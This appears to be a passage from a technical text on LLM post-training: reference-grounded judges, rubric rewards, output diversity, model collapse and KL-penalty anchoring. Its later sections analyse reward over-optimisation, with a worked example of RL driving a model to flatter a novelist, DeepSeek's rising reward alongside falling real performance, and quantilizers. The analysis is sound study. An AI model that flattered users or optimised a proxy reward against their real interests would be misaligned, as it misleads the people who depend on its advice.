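People aren't the only possible source of outside information. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, studied tasks for which no program can check the answer, and had GPT-4o write references for 11 less capable judges. They tested the judges on five sets of comparisons that people had already decided. In the adversarial set, someone had deliberately made the worse answer look attractive, and InstruSum consists of summaries written to detailed instructions. The figures are the judges' average accuracy in per cent:

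| Dataset | Comparisons | Standard prompt, no reference | New prompt, no reference | New prompt with GPT-4o reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 100 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 86.8 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 319 | 61.7 | 67.8 | 74.9 |
| MT-Bench | 200 | 74.6 | 70.9 | 76.7 |
| InstruSum | 411 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| HREF (five task types) | 355 | 72.0 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| Average of the five | – | 72.3 | 73.7 | 79.1 |

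Shi and colleagues report that average accuracy rose 6.8 points, from 72.3% to 79.1%. Better instructions account for 1.4 points, and adding the reference accounts for the other 5.4. The judge also needs instructions for using the reference. The new prompt has it check facts against the reference and penalise material that goes beyond it. With the less specific prompt from *HREF* and the same GPT-4o references, average accuracy was only 74.8%.

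Whether a reference answer provides grounding depends on the model judging with it. GPT-4o's answers raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. GPT-4o itself scored 87.6% when judging with its own answers as references and 86.8% without them.

This study offers little evidence about human references. A co-author who specialises in language processing edited 23 of GPT-4o's references without seeing the answers that the judges would compare. With these edits, GPT-4o's accuracy on the adversarial set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. The researchers had picked the 23 from cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its score on them could hardly fall. But three other judges also improved by nearly two points each with the same edits, which suggests that the corrections helped.

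Shi and colleagues next used such judges to train two small models. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote references for 60,000 prompts at a total cost of about $40. The small models first learned to copy these references through SFT. Each then wrote five answers to every prompt and acted as its own judge, comparing all ten possible pairs with the reference in view. The best and worst of the five became a preferred and a dispreferred answer for DPO. LLM judges scored the results against GPT-4's answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

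| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO judged without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO judged with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

The references kept helping after the models had copied them. The results in the last row are also about as good as those of DPO with ArmoRM, a specialised reward model of similar size, which scored between 58.6 and 73.9 on the same four tests. The experiment shows that a model can learn more from an outside answer when a judge uses it than by copying alone. Because no person wrote any of the training references, it doesn't settle whether people should write those answers.

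### Turning an expert's answer into a rubric

A judge with a whole reference answer can still be distracted by its wording. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore had a model break each reference answer down into a rubric. The reward for an answer $\hat{y}$ to prompt $x$ is the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_j w_j}$$

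where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The researchers used a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

Three criteria could come from the technician's note. The answer should name the hose rubbing on the bracket as the cause (essential), advise checking the machine while it is hot (important) and not recommend replacing the seals again (avoiding a mistake). The model's neat list, which starts with the seals, would score 0. An answer that names the hose and doesn't recommend replacing the seals, but omits the advice to check the machine hot, would score 1.9 out of 2.6, or 0.73. None of the criteria concerns the technician's spelling, so the model can learn the content and keep its own style.

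Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way with GRPO, using 16 answers to each prompt and GPT-4o mini as the judge. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10 instead of adding up the weights. To compare sources of rubrics, the researchers trained on about 3,500 health conversations from the first HealthBench and tested on 1,000 others:

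| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge with no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Copying expert answers gave the lowest score, and turning reference answers into a rubric gave the highest. Compared with using a judge that had neither a reference answer nor a rubric, adding a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, a rubric written without references by 8.1, and a rubric based on references by 12.0. Some of the benefit therefore comes from having a rubric at all, but the reference answers contributed 3.9 points that the rubric-writing model couldn't supply from its own knowledge.

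HealthBench scores answers with physician-written rubrics, so the test favours models trained on rubrics over those trained by SFT. This advantage doesn't affect the comparison between rubrics written with and without reference answers, which is the better evidence for grounding. In the study's larger experiments on medicine and science, the references came from existing datasets and included answers by stronger models as well as experts, so those results can't show how much the human answers contributed.

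The method has since spread. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, covers work that adds rubrics even when a program can check the final answer, because a correct answer may come from bad reasoning.

### Translation without reference translations

If an automatic score is good enough, a developer may not need references during training. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, tested this with a 600-million-parameter version of the translation model NLLB-200. They trained it to translate about 1,000 English sentences into each of 13 languages. They trained one copy with SFT on human translations of those sentences. They trained the other with GRPO on the English sentences alone, using the average of two automatic scores as the reward: LaBSE, which measures how similar two sentences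 are in meaning, and COMET-Kiwi, which predicts how a professional would rate a translation.

The table shows the gains on new sentences in chrF++, which measures how closely a translation's characters and words match those of a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows how well the combined score ranked translations of known quality, where 1 is perfect:

| Language | Gain from SFT (three passes) | Gain from GRPO | Reliability of the combined score |
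|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 2.48 | 2.93 | 0.947 |
| Tibetan | 2.85 | 3.01 | 0.872 |
| Belarusian | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.958 |
| Bengali | 2.15 | 1.99 | 0.943 |
| Polish | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.949 |
| Swahili | 2.70 | 1.88 | 0.945 |
| Turkish | 1.80 | 0.95 | 0.940 |
| Arabic | 1.27 | 0.10 | 0.964 |

GRPO roughly matched or beat SFT for the first five languages but barely improved Arabic. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's already good Arabic and partly to COMET-Kiwi, which they say can't reliably score a language that builds words by fitting vowels around a root of consonants. Their own reliability test is evidence against the second explanation, because the combined score did better on Arabic than on any other language. The test used deliberately damaged translations, which are easier to rank than a dozen similar attempts by one model, so the score may still have failed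 during training, but the paper gives no direct evidence of this.

Tibetan is a better example of an unreliable score. COMET-Kiwi alone could hardly tell good Tibetan from bad, with a correlation of only 0.12. GRPO matched SFT on chrF++, but on COMET-22, a metric that compares translations with a human reference, it gained 0.004 against SFT's 0.068. In a longer training run the Tibetan output collapsed almost completely. GRPO judges each attempt by how far its reward $r_i$ lies from the group's average:

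$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

When all the attempts got nearly the same reward, the denominator became tiny, and meaningless differences between them caused large changes to the model.

Readers also might not notice the 1.2-point gap between SFT and GRPO in Arabic. In a small check with one annotator per language, the annotator for Traditional Chinese, where the gain was about 4 points, clearly preferred the GRPO translations, but the annotators for three languages with gains below 2 points had no significant preference.

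Automatic scores described as "reference-free" still depend on human answers. LaBSE learned from sentences paired with their translations, and COMET-Kiwi learned from professional translators' ratings. Both reuse this human-supplied information to score new sentences.

### When no judge is good enough

References therefore matter most where no trustworthy judge exists. A reference changes few verdicts when the judge can already answer the question correctly, but without a reference, a judge may do little better than guess on questions it can't answer, such as those GPT-4o got wrong.

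This is a particular problem for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Developers can have people label some of the answers and use those labels to correct the judge's bias on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that this at most halves the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In that case, an evaluation that would need 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs at least 500, however many verdicts the judge adds.

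Specialised local work poses a similar problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports how three models did on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals over public contracts. An LLM judge's marks differed substantially from those of the examining committee, which included experienced judges. Newer models surely know more Polish law, but the way the committee expects candidates to apply it is partly local practice.

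Evaluators often give the judge model an expert's solution. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the judge, an older and fairly small model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a rubric and an answer from the instructor's solution to each business case. Having an expert's solution doesn't guarantee good grading. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had models grade 330 answers with the correct answer in the prompt. By the stricter of its two counts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human grade for 69% of them and Llama 3.1 8B for 54%.

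### Wrong references, stronger models and documents

A judge that trusts a reference will also trust its mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues gave their five judges different kinds of reference and measured the average agreement with the analysts:

| Reference | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct by people | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

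A wrong reference does about as much harm as a correct one does good. If a share $e$ of the references is wrong, and kappa averages roughly like an ordinary score, references help as long as

$$0.69(1 - e) + 0.21e > 0.46$$

which holds for $e$ below about 48%. That sounds generous, but 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that the researchers checked in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. At that rate the expected agreement is 0.51, barely better than with no reference.

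Judges sometimes noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it. They can do this only when they know the subject well enough, so they wouldn't catch a technician who blames the wrong hose. For facts the judge can't check, a developer needs a second person who has seen the machine, or a test such as replacing the hose.

The table also suggests that a stronger model could often replace the human writer. GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed gave about two-thirds of the benefit of human ones, and Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference answer's correctness matters more than who wrote it. But confirming an answer requires someone who knows the truth. The researchers warn that a judge given its own model's answers may favour that model more. A developer whose model is the strongest available also has no stronger model to use.

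Documents can be better references than answers written by people or models. A dated record of a company's past share price is more trustworthy than an expert's memory, and nobody needs to write an ideal answer. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, has its judge check answers against evidence from the relevant date instead of a reference answer. The researchers separately tested the judge against ratings by people who didn't know which system had written each answer.

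But no document explains why the machine is leaking until the technician writes one. A search system can then retrieve the note, and a model can turn it into a clear explanation. The note is more useful if it also gives the date, the machine and how the technician found the cause, because a judge or another technician can use those details to check later answers.

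## Human answers as a source of variety

Every good answer about a leaking bottling machine names the same cause, but many requests have more than one good answer. If ten people each ask a friend what to buy a sister who has just moved into a flat, the friends will suggest plants, toolkits, restaurant vouchers and other things, and most of the suggestions will be fine. A model that suggests a plant to all ten might win every comparison with a friend's answer and still be less useful to the group. Win rates can't measure this, because each comparison covers only one pair of answers.

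Researchers use the word "diversity" for at least four things:

- Answer variety is how many different answers one prompt receives, such as a plant and a toolkit for the sister.
- Writer variety is how much individual writers differ in their habits, knowledge and mistakes. It let the chess models described earlier outplay the people they had copied, because different players blundered in different positions.
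- Population variety is how much groups of people differ. A suitable present in Lagos may be an odd one in Oslo.
- Prompt variety is the range of requests in a dataset.

A dataset can have a lot of one kind of variety and little of another. If one contractor answers 10,000 different questions, the prompts vary but the writer doesn't. If a thousand students at the same university write the answers, the dataset has many writers, but they represent few populations.

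### Counting different answers

Answer variety is the easiest of these to measure. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers to each prompt and grouped those that serve the same purpose for the user. Two answers count as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so the same story with new character names isn't a new answer. A small model, trained on 1,000 pairs the researchers had labelled, classifies the answers. It matched their labels on 79% of 100 further pairs.

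Suppose a model's ten suggestions for the sister are, in order, plant, candle, plant, plant, toolkit, plant, candle, plant, candle and plant. They form three groups, so the score is 3 out of 10. This count ignores how uneven the groups are. The effective number of groups takes that into account:

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. Here the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $N$ is 2.5. If eight answers had been plants and the other two a candle and a toolkit, there would still be three groups, but $N$ would be 1.9.

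Zhang and colleagues also combine variety and quality in one score. They assume that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability 0.8, and that a repeated answer is worth nothing. If each of the ten suggestions scores 8 out of 10 by itself, the list scores only 4.0 because seven are repeats.

The researchers tested 20 models, which are now old. In ten attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 different answers on average and GPT-4o gave 2.9. Smaller models varied more. Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7 different answers and Llama 3.3 70B gave only 2.5, though many of the small model's answers were poor. The researchers also wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts, and these were more varied than most models' answers. The researchers all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have differed more.

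### Why post-training narrows a model's answers

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed habit. If training reached the maximum of the InstructGPT objective, which weighs reward against distance from the SFT model, the model would give each answer the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the SFT model suggests plants and toolkits equally often, and the reward model scores plants 0.05 points higher. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the trained model would suggest plants about 12 times as often as toolkits ($e^{2.5}$). Training usually stops before the ratio gets that high, but it still raises the ratio.

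A gap of 0.05 points between two answers' scores may mean nothing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each answer to 50 open-ended prompts, with 15 answers per prompt. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating much less well among answers that people considered similarly good. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the human ratings of those answers differ so little. But it means that reinforcement learning often amplifies a preference that people don't share.

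Narrow training data can do the damage even earlier. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after every training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

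| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

In its SFT stage, Think trained on reasoning and answers from just two other models. Instruct started from the resulting model and trained on answers from a broader mix of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the number of sources may not explain the whole effect. Because models wrote most of the answers in both datasets, the experiment can't show how much variety human answers would have preserved.

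Some of the variety was lost because the model made fewer mistakes, which is an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% remained on instructions with checkable requirements. Most of the loss on the instructions was therefore in variety among correct answers.

The trade-off between quality and variety was clearest in fiction. An LLM judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 of their stories had only as much variety as 2.6 completely different ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

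A developer may be able to increase both quality and variety. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) switches between a base model and its post-trained version from token to token, and gets better combinations of quality and variety than single models do. The extra variety comes from the base model, which learned it from text written mostly by people who did not intend it as a demonstration.

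### How alike different models are

Different models tend to give similar answers to the same request, so switching models may not give users very different suggestions. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, sampling 50 answers from each of 25 models. They converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about wealth and self-help.

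The models do converge, but less than these figures suggest. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but that baseline is too low for answers to the same request, which share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues therefore sorted answers to the same prompt by their main idea and compared only those with different ideas, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The median similarity was still about 0.7. Depending on how they sorted the answers, 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.

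It is also unclear how much people would converge on these prompts. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. That comparison is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and people might choose it nearly as often. The researchers tried to collect human answers for three prompts but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. *NoveltyBench* does include human answers, but they come from a small group, and the models tested alongside them are old. There is good evidence that models repeat themselves, but no good estimate of how much less varied today's best models are than people.

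### The model collapse argument

If models' answers are narrower than people's, a model that trains on them may become narrower still, and so may its successors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. In its simplest form, each model copies its training data perfectly and then writes all the data for the next model:

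1. The data are a finite sample. If an answer has probability $q$, a sample of $M$ answers omits it with probability $(1-q)^M$. For a 1-in-1,000 answer and a sample of 1,000, that is 37%.
2. A model trained on a sample without the answer never gives it, so no later model can learn it.
3. Every generation loses more answers, starting with the rare ones, until only one is left. The chance that a particular answer is the survivor equals its original probability.

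Real models also copy imperfectly, and their successors learn the errors. The researchers fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new generation on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, the model deteriorated only slightly. They generated the text with a method that searches for highly probable continuations, which probably sped up the loss of rare ones.

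Developers don't normally throw away their old data, however. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. For a simple linear model they could work out how the error grows. These are approximate errors after $n$ generations, as multiples of the first generation's:

| Training data in each generation | Error | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ |
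|---|---|---|---|
| New output only, same amount each time | $n$ | 10 | 100 |
| New output only, growing amount | $\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/i$ | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all output so far | at most $\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/i^2$ | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. A larger dataset slows the growth of the error, but stopping it requires keeping the earlier data.

Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so that experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, even when models wrote it. Image models trained on accumulated data still produced varied faces but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses, so rare features can disappear even when the average error stays low.

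Some researchers reject the reply. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and other work finding that collapse persists when developers mix real and synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) stresses that the share of real data must stay high enough. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, so they don't count a model whose error settles at a permanently higher level.

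In practice, developers have avoided the worst outcomes. Lambert writes that failures mostly occur when a model trains on its own unfiltered, repetitive output, and that developers can largely prevent them with human data, several teacher models, duplicate removal and strict filters. He considers synthetic data necessary for the best performance. Mixing synthetic and ordinary text can also work well in pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) got the best results for rephrased text with a mix of about 30% rephrased text and 70% ordinary web text.

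The collapse argument is therefore a good reason to keep human text in the training data, but it only weakly supports commissioning more demonstrations, because old web pages and books also preserve rare answers. The exception is subjects that nobody had written about when developers collected that text.

### What a small share of human examples adds

Fine-tuning for a particular task tests new human examples more directly. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, used eight datasets in which a model either checks a claim against a text or answers a question about one. They kept the number of training examples fixed and gradually replaced human-written examples with ones from GPT-3.5. Replacing the first 90% usually lowered performance only slightly, and replacing the last 10% caused most of the decline. In training sets of 5,000, replacing just 125 synthetic examples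 with human ones reliably improved performance. The pattern held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic examples.

Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would help as much as 200 extra human ones. The median estimates for four datasets ranged from 237 to 36,901. At the highest estimate, human examples would be cheaper if each cost less than about 185 times as much as a synthetic one. Ashok and May warn against taking these figures literally because they come from extending a fitted curve.

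Variety may not explain why human examples help. The synthetic examples contained fewer duplicates than the human ones in five of the eight datasets, and they drew on more parts of the source texts. They also reused more of the source's wording, whereas people tended to rephrase it. People also wrote the test questions, so a few human examples may have helped by showing the model how people phrase things. Human examples still helped when the training and test questions came from different datasets, but people's phrasing could be similar across datasets.

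Later tests had mixed results. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) tested text classification in many languages and found that human and synthetic examples worked equally well up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, adding human examples kept improving the results, while the gains from synthetic ones levelled off. With 400 examples, the gap reached 10% for languages with little or moderate training data and 5% for the best-supported ones. But *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that models trained on synthetic programs performed about as well as those trained on human ones, although the human programs were more varied in style. Stylistic variety may matter less when programs are judged only on whether they work.

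### Several translations of the same novel

Literary translation is a better test of human variety, because several experts have often translated the same book. In *The Phantom of the Opera*, one translator rendered the French word *mimique* as "dumb-show", which brings out its theatrical associations. Other translators chose differently, and a reader who compares their versions learns more about the original than they could from any one of them.

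Wu, Wieting and Smith (2026), in *Learning from Many Voices*, fine-tuned models on about 35,000 paragraphs from French books. One dataset had two or more expert translations of each paragraph. Another had one expert translation of each, plus enough paraphrases by the model Gemma 3 to match the first dataset's total. Professional translators compared one model's translations after each kind of training. They preferred those from the fully human training 50.4% of the time and those from the mixed training 32.1% of the time, with the rest tied.

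The paraphrases started from one translator's interpretation of the French, so they could vary the wording more easily than the interpretation. They also introduced errors, which may explain part of the gap. Using several human translations instead of one increased the word overlap between the model's translations and an expert's for two of the three models, but reduced it for the third.

Too much variety was harmful. The researchers sorted paragraphs by how closely their human translations agreed in meaning, then trained models on different groups. Translators preferred the model trained on the group with the most agreement 75.8% of the time, and the model trained on the group with the least 10.8% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably came from mismatched paragraphs rather than different interpretations. The trained models were also small, and two of the three commercial systems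 in the study scored higher than the best of them without being fine-tuned. The result shows that models can learn something from several human translations that they don't learn from paraphrases, but it doesn't show that the strongest systems still need those translations.

### Cheaper sources of variety

Personas, better prompts and several teacher models all cost less than a large pool of writers.

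Personas are most useful for prompt variety. A developer can ask a model what a beekeeper, a night nurse and a retired judge might each want to know. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses many personas to produce far more varied synthetic data than a model generates without them. Real users also supply new requests at no extra cost, so prompt variety is a poor reason to pay people for answers.

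Prompting can add some variety to answers. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to think of the metaphor most models would choose and pick another. Embedding-based measures of variety rose sharply, and the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Much of the measured gain may have come from new wording. Zhang and colleagues found that models can also give more distinct answers when they see their earlier ones and are asked for another. That works for a developer building a dataset, but a user who asks once still gets the usual answer.

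Several teacher models can stand in for some writer variety. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers to the same questions from different sources. They then measured how predictable its new answers were to the original Llama, using perplexity, which is 1 for text that a model predicts with certainty:

| Source of training answers | Average perplexity of new answers |
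|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 |
| Llama itself | 1.26 |
| Four models | 1.38 |
| People | 2.68 |

Using four teacher models prevented the loss of variety that came from using one, but human answers had a much larger effect. Some of the variety in human answers isn't useful, since mistakes also make text harder to predict. Jiang and colleagues measured a similarity between models that may explain why extra teachers add less variety than extra people would.

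Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, combined up to about 15 models per video to imitate the comments under thousands of YouTube videos. They gave each model one aspect to write about, such as a technical comparison or a joke that regular viewers would recognise. The combined comments were closer to the human ones than a single model's were, but still less varied. In the main experiment, the aspects came from the human comments, so people supplied part of the variety.

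Population variety is the hardest kind to replace. A model can write as a grandmother in rural Bolivia, but it can only use what it has learned about such people, which may be mostly what outsiders wrote. Ashok and May cite a 2024 study in which language models gave unreliable results when they stood in for respondents to political surveys. Newer models may imitate well-documented groups better, but a developer can't check the imitation without asking members of the group. Hiring more writers doesn't solve the problem if they all come from the same few places. A few hundred answers from people missing from the data may add more population variety than thousands from the usual contractors.

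## Whether demonstrations keep a model close to what people want

A novelist shows an assistant the first chapter of her book, which starts too slowly, and asks whether to send it to literary agents. When a company's contractors answered similar requests, 99 in 100 pointed out such problems and 1 in 100 called the chapter brilliant. But the judges who supplied the preference data liked praise, so the reward model scores flattering replies higher. Reinforcement learning will make flattery more common unless something keeps the model's replies close to the contractors'.

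Anchoring means keeping a model's behaviour close to what people do or want while training optimises it for a score. The argument that demonstrations can provide an anchor has three premises:

1. What people do shows what they want.
2. Optimising a score moves a model away from what people want, because the score omits some things and gets others wrong.
3. A model that stays close to human behaviour can't move far in that direction.

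The argument doesn't depend on the contractors writing well. Even if readers preferred a model's reply every time, the contractors' replies could still show that people rarely flatter a novelist who wants advice.

### How a penalty limits the drift

InstructGPT's penalty is one case of a general method, in which the developer looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

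where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model that serves as the anchor. The best possible solution is the formula behind the example of plants and toolkits, now with the constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

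This follows from writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reward model scores the flattering reply 2 points above all the others. The table shows how often the fully trained model would flatter the novelist, for two different reference policies:

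| $\beta$ | Reference flatters 1 time in 100 | Reference flatters 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 2% |

Demonstrations work well to keep a model close to what people want when the penalty for moving away from the reference model is strong, or when people almost never do the unwanted thing. With a weak penalty, one contractor in a hundred writing flattering answers is enough to make the model flatter nearly every time. If the reference model never gives a particular answer, the trained model won't either, however high the reward. This also excludes good answers that nobody thought of.

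The penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, regardless of whether the change matters. At $\beta = 0.2$, the switch from honest advice to flattery amounts to a KL divergence of about 4.6. A model could reach about the same divergence by slightly changing its punctuation and word choice over a 300-token reply, at about 0.015 per token.

### When a rising score makes answers worse

A reward model can be right about most answers and still cause trouble. Suppose one contractor in five gives the novelist excellent advice. The reward model scores that advice 1 point above ordinary advice, and it really is 1 point better. Flattery scores 2 points above ordinary advice but is really 1 point worse. As the penalty gets weaker, the averages change as follows:

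| Penalty | Excellent advice | Flattery | Average reward | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 39% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 53% | 19% | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 12% | 88% | 1.88 | −0.76 |

At first, training mostly makes the excellent advice more common. Later the flattery replaces it, and the replies get worse while the reward keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, which Lambert attributes to the reward being at best a proxy for the real goal.

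The Chinese company DeepSeek saw the same pattern in practice. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that when they trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose as the model's results on programming contests fell. They limited the damage by using such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. For mathematics and programming, they checked answers with simple rules or test programs instead of reward models.

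### Quantilizers and the limits of the theory

In theory, the penalty also gives less protection when the reward model's error is larger. At $\beta = 1$, flattery reaches 7% with a 2-point advantage and 99.6% with a 10-point advantage.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design without this weakness, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't account for market crashes. An agent that looks for the most profitable action might cause a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what human traders do, ranks them by expected profit, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

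If people take action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability of at most $p(a)/q$. For any harm $c$ that can't be negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{people}}[c]$$

If $q$ is 10%, the novelist's assistant would flatter her at most 10% of the time, however much the reward model overrates flattery. It would also write better replies than the average contractor if the reward model ranks most of the other replies correctly.

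The guarantee limits harm only relative to how often people cause it. If one trader in 10,000 does something that crashes the market, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1% might do it one time in 100. The guarantee is weaker when the goal is performance far beyond the human range. Finding a strategy that only one trader in a million would think of requires a $q$ of about one in a million, which allows a millionfold increase in harm. The bound also assumes that the quantilizer chooses a whole course of action at once. An agent that picks from the top 10% separately at each of three steps could make a harmful sequence up to 1,000 times as likely.

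### What DeepSeek learned by leaving demonstrations out

DeepSeek's experiments test in practice what happens to a model without demonstrations to anchor it. Guo and colleagues suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what a model explores, partly because people's written solutions leave out much of the checking behind them. That would be another reason for the imitation limit.

The researchers therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any SFT. They gave a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and had it write 16 attempts at each. GRPO then made the better attempts more likely. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer between the required markers. The researchers asked for reasoning but didn't show the model how to do it.

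Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's. The model began to write much longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. It also used words associated with second thoughts, such as "wait" and "mistake", five to seven times as often.

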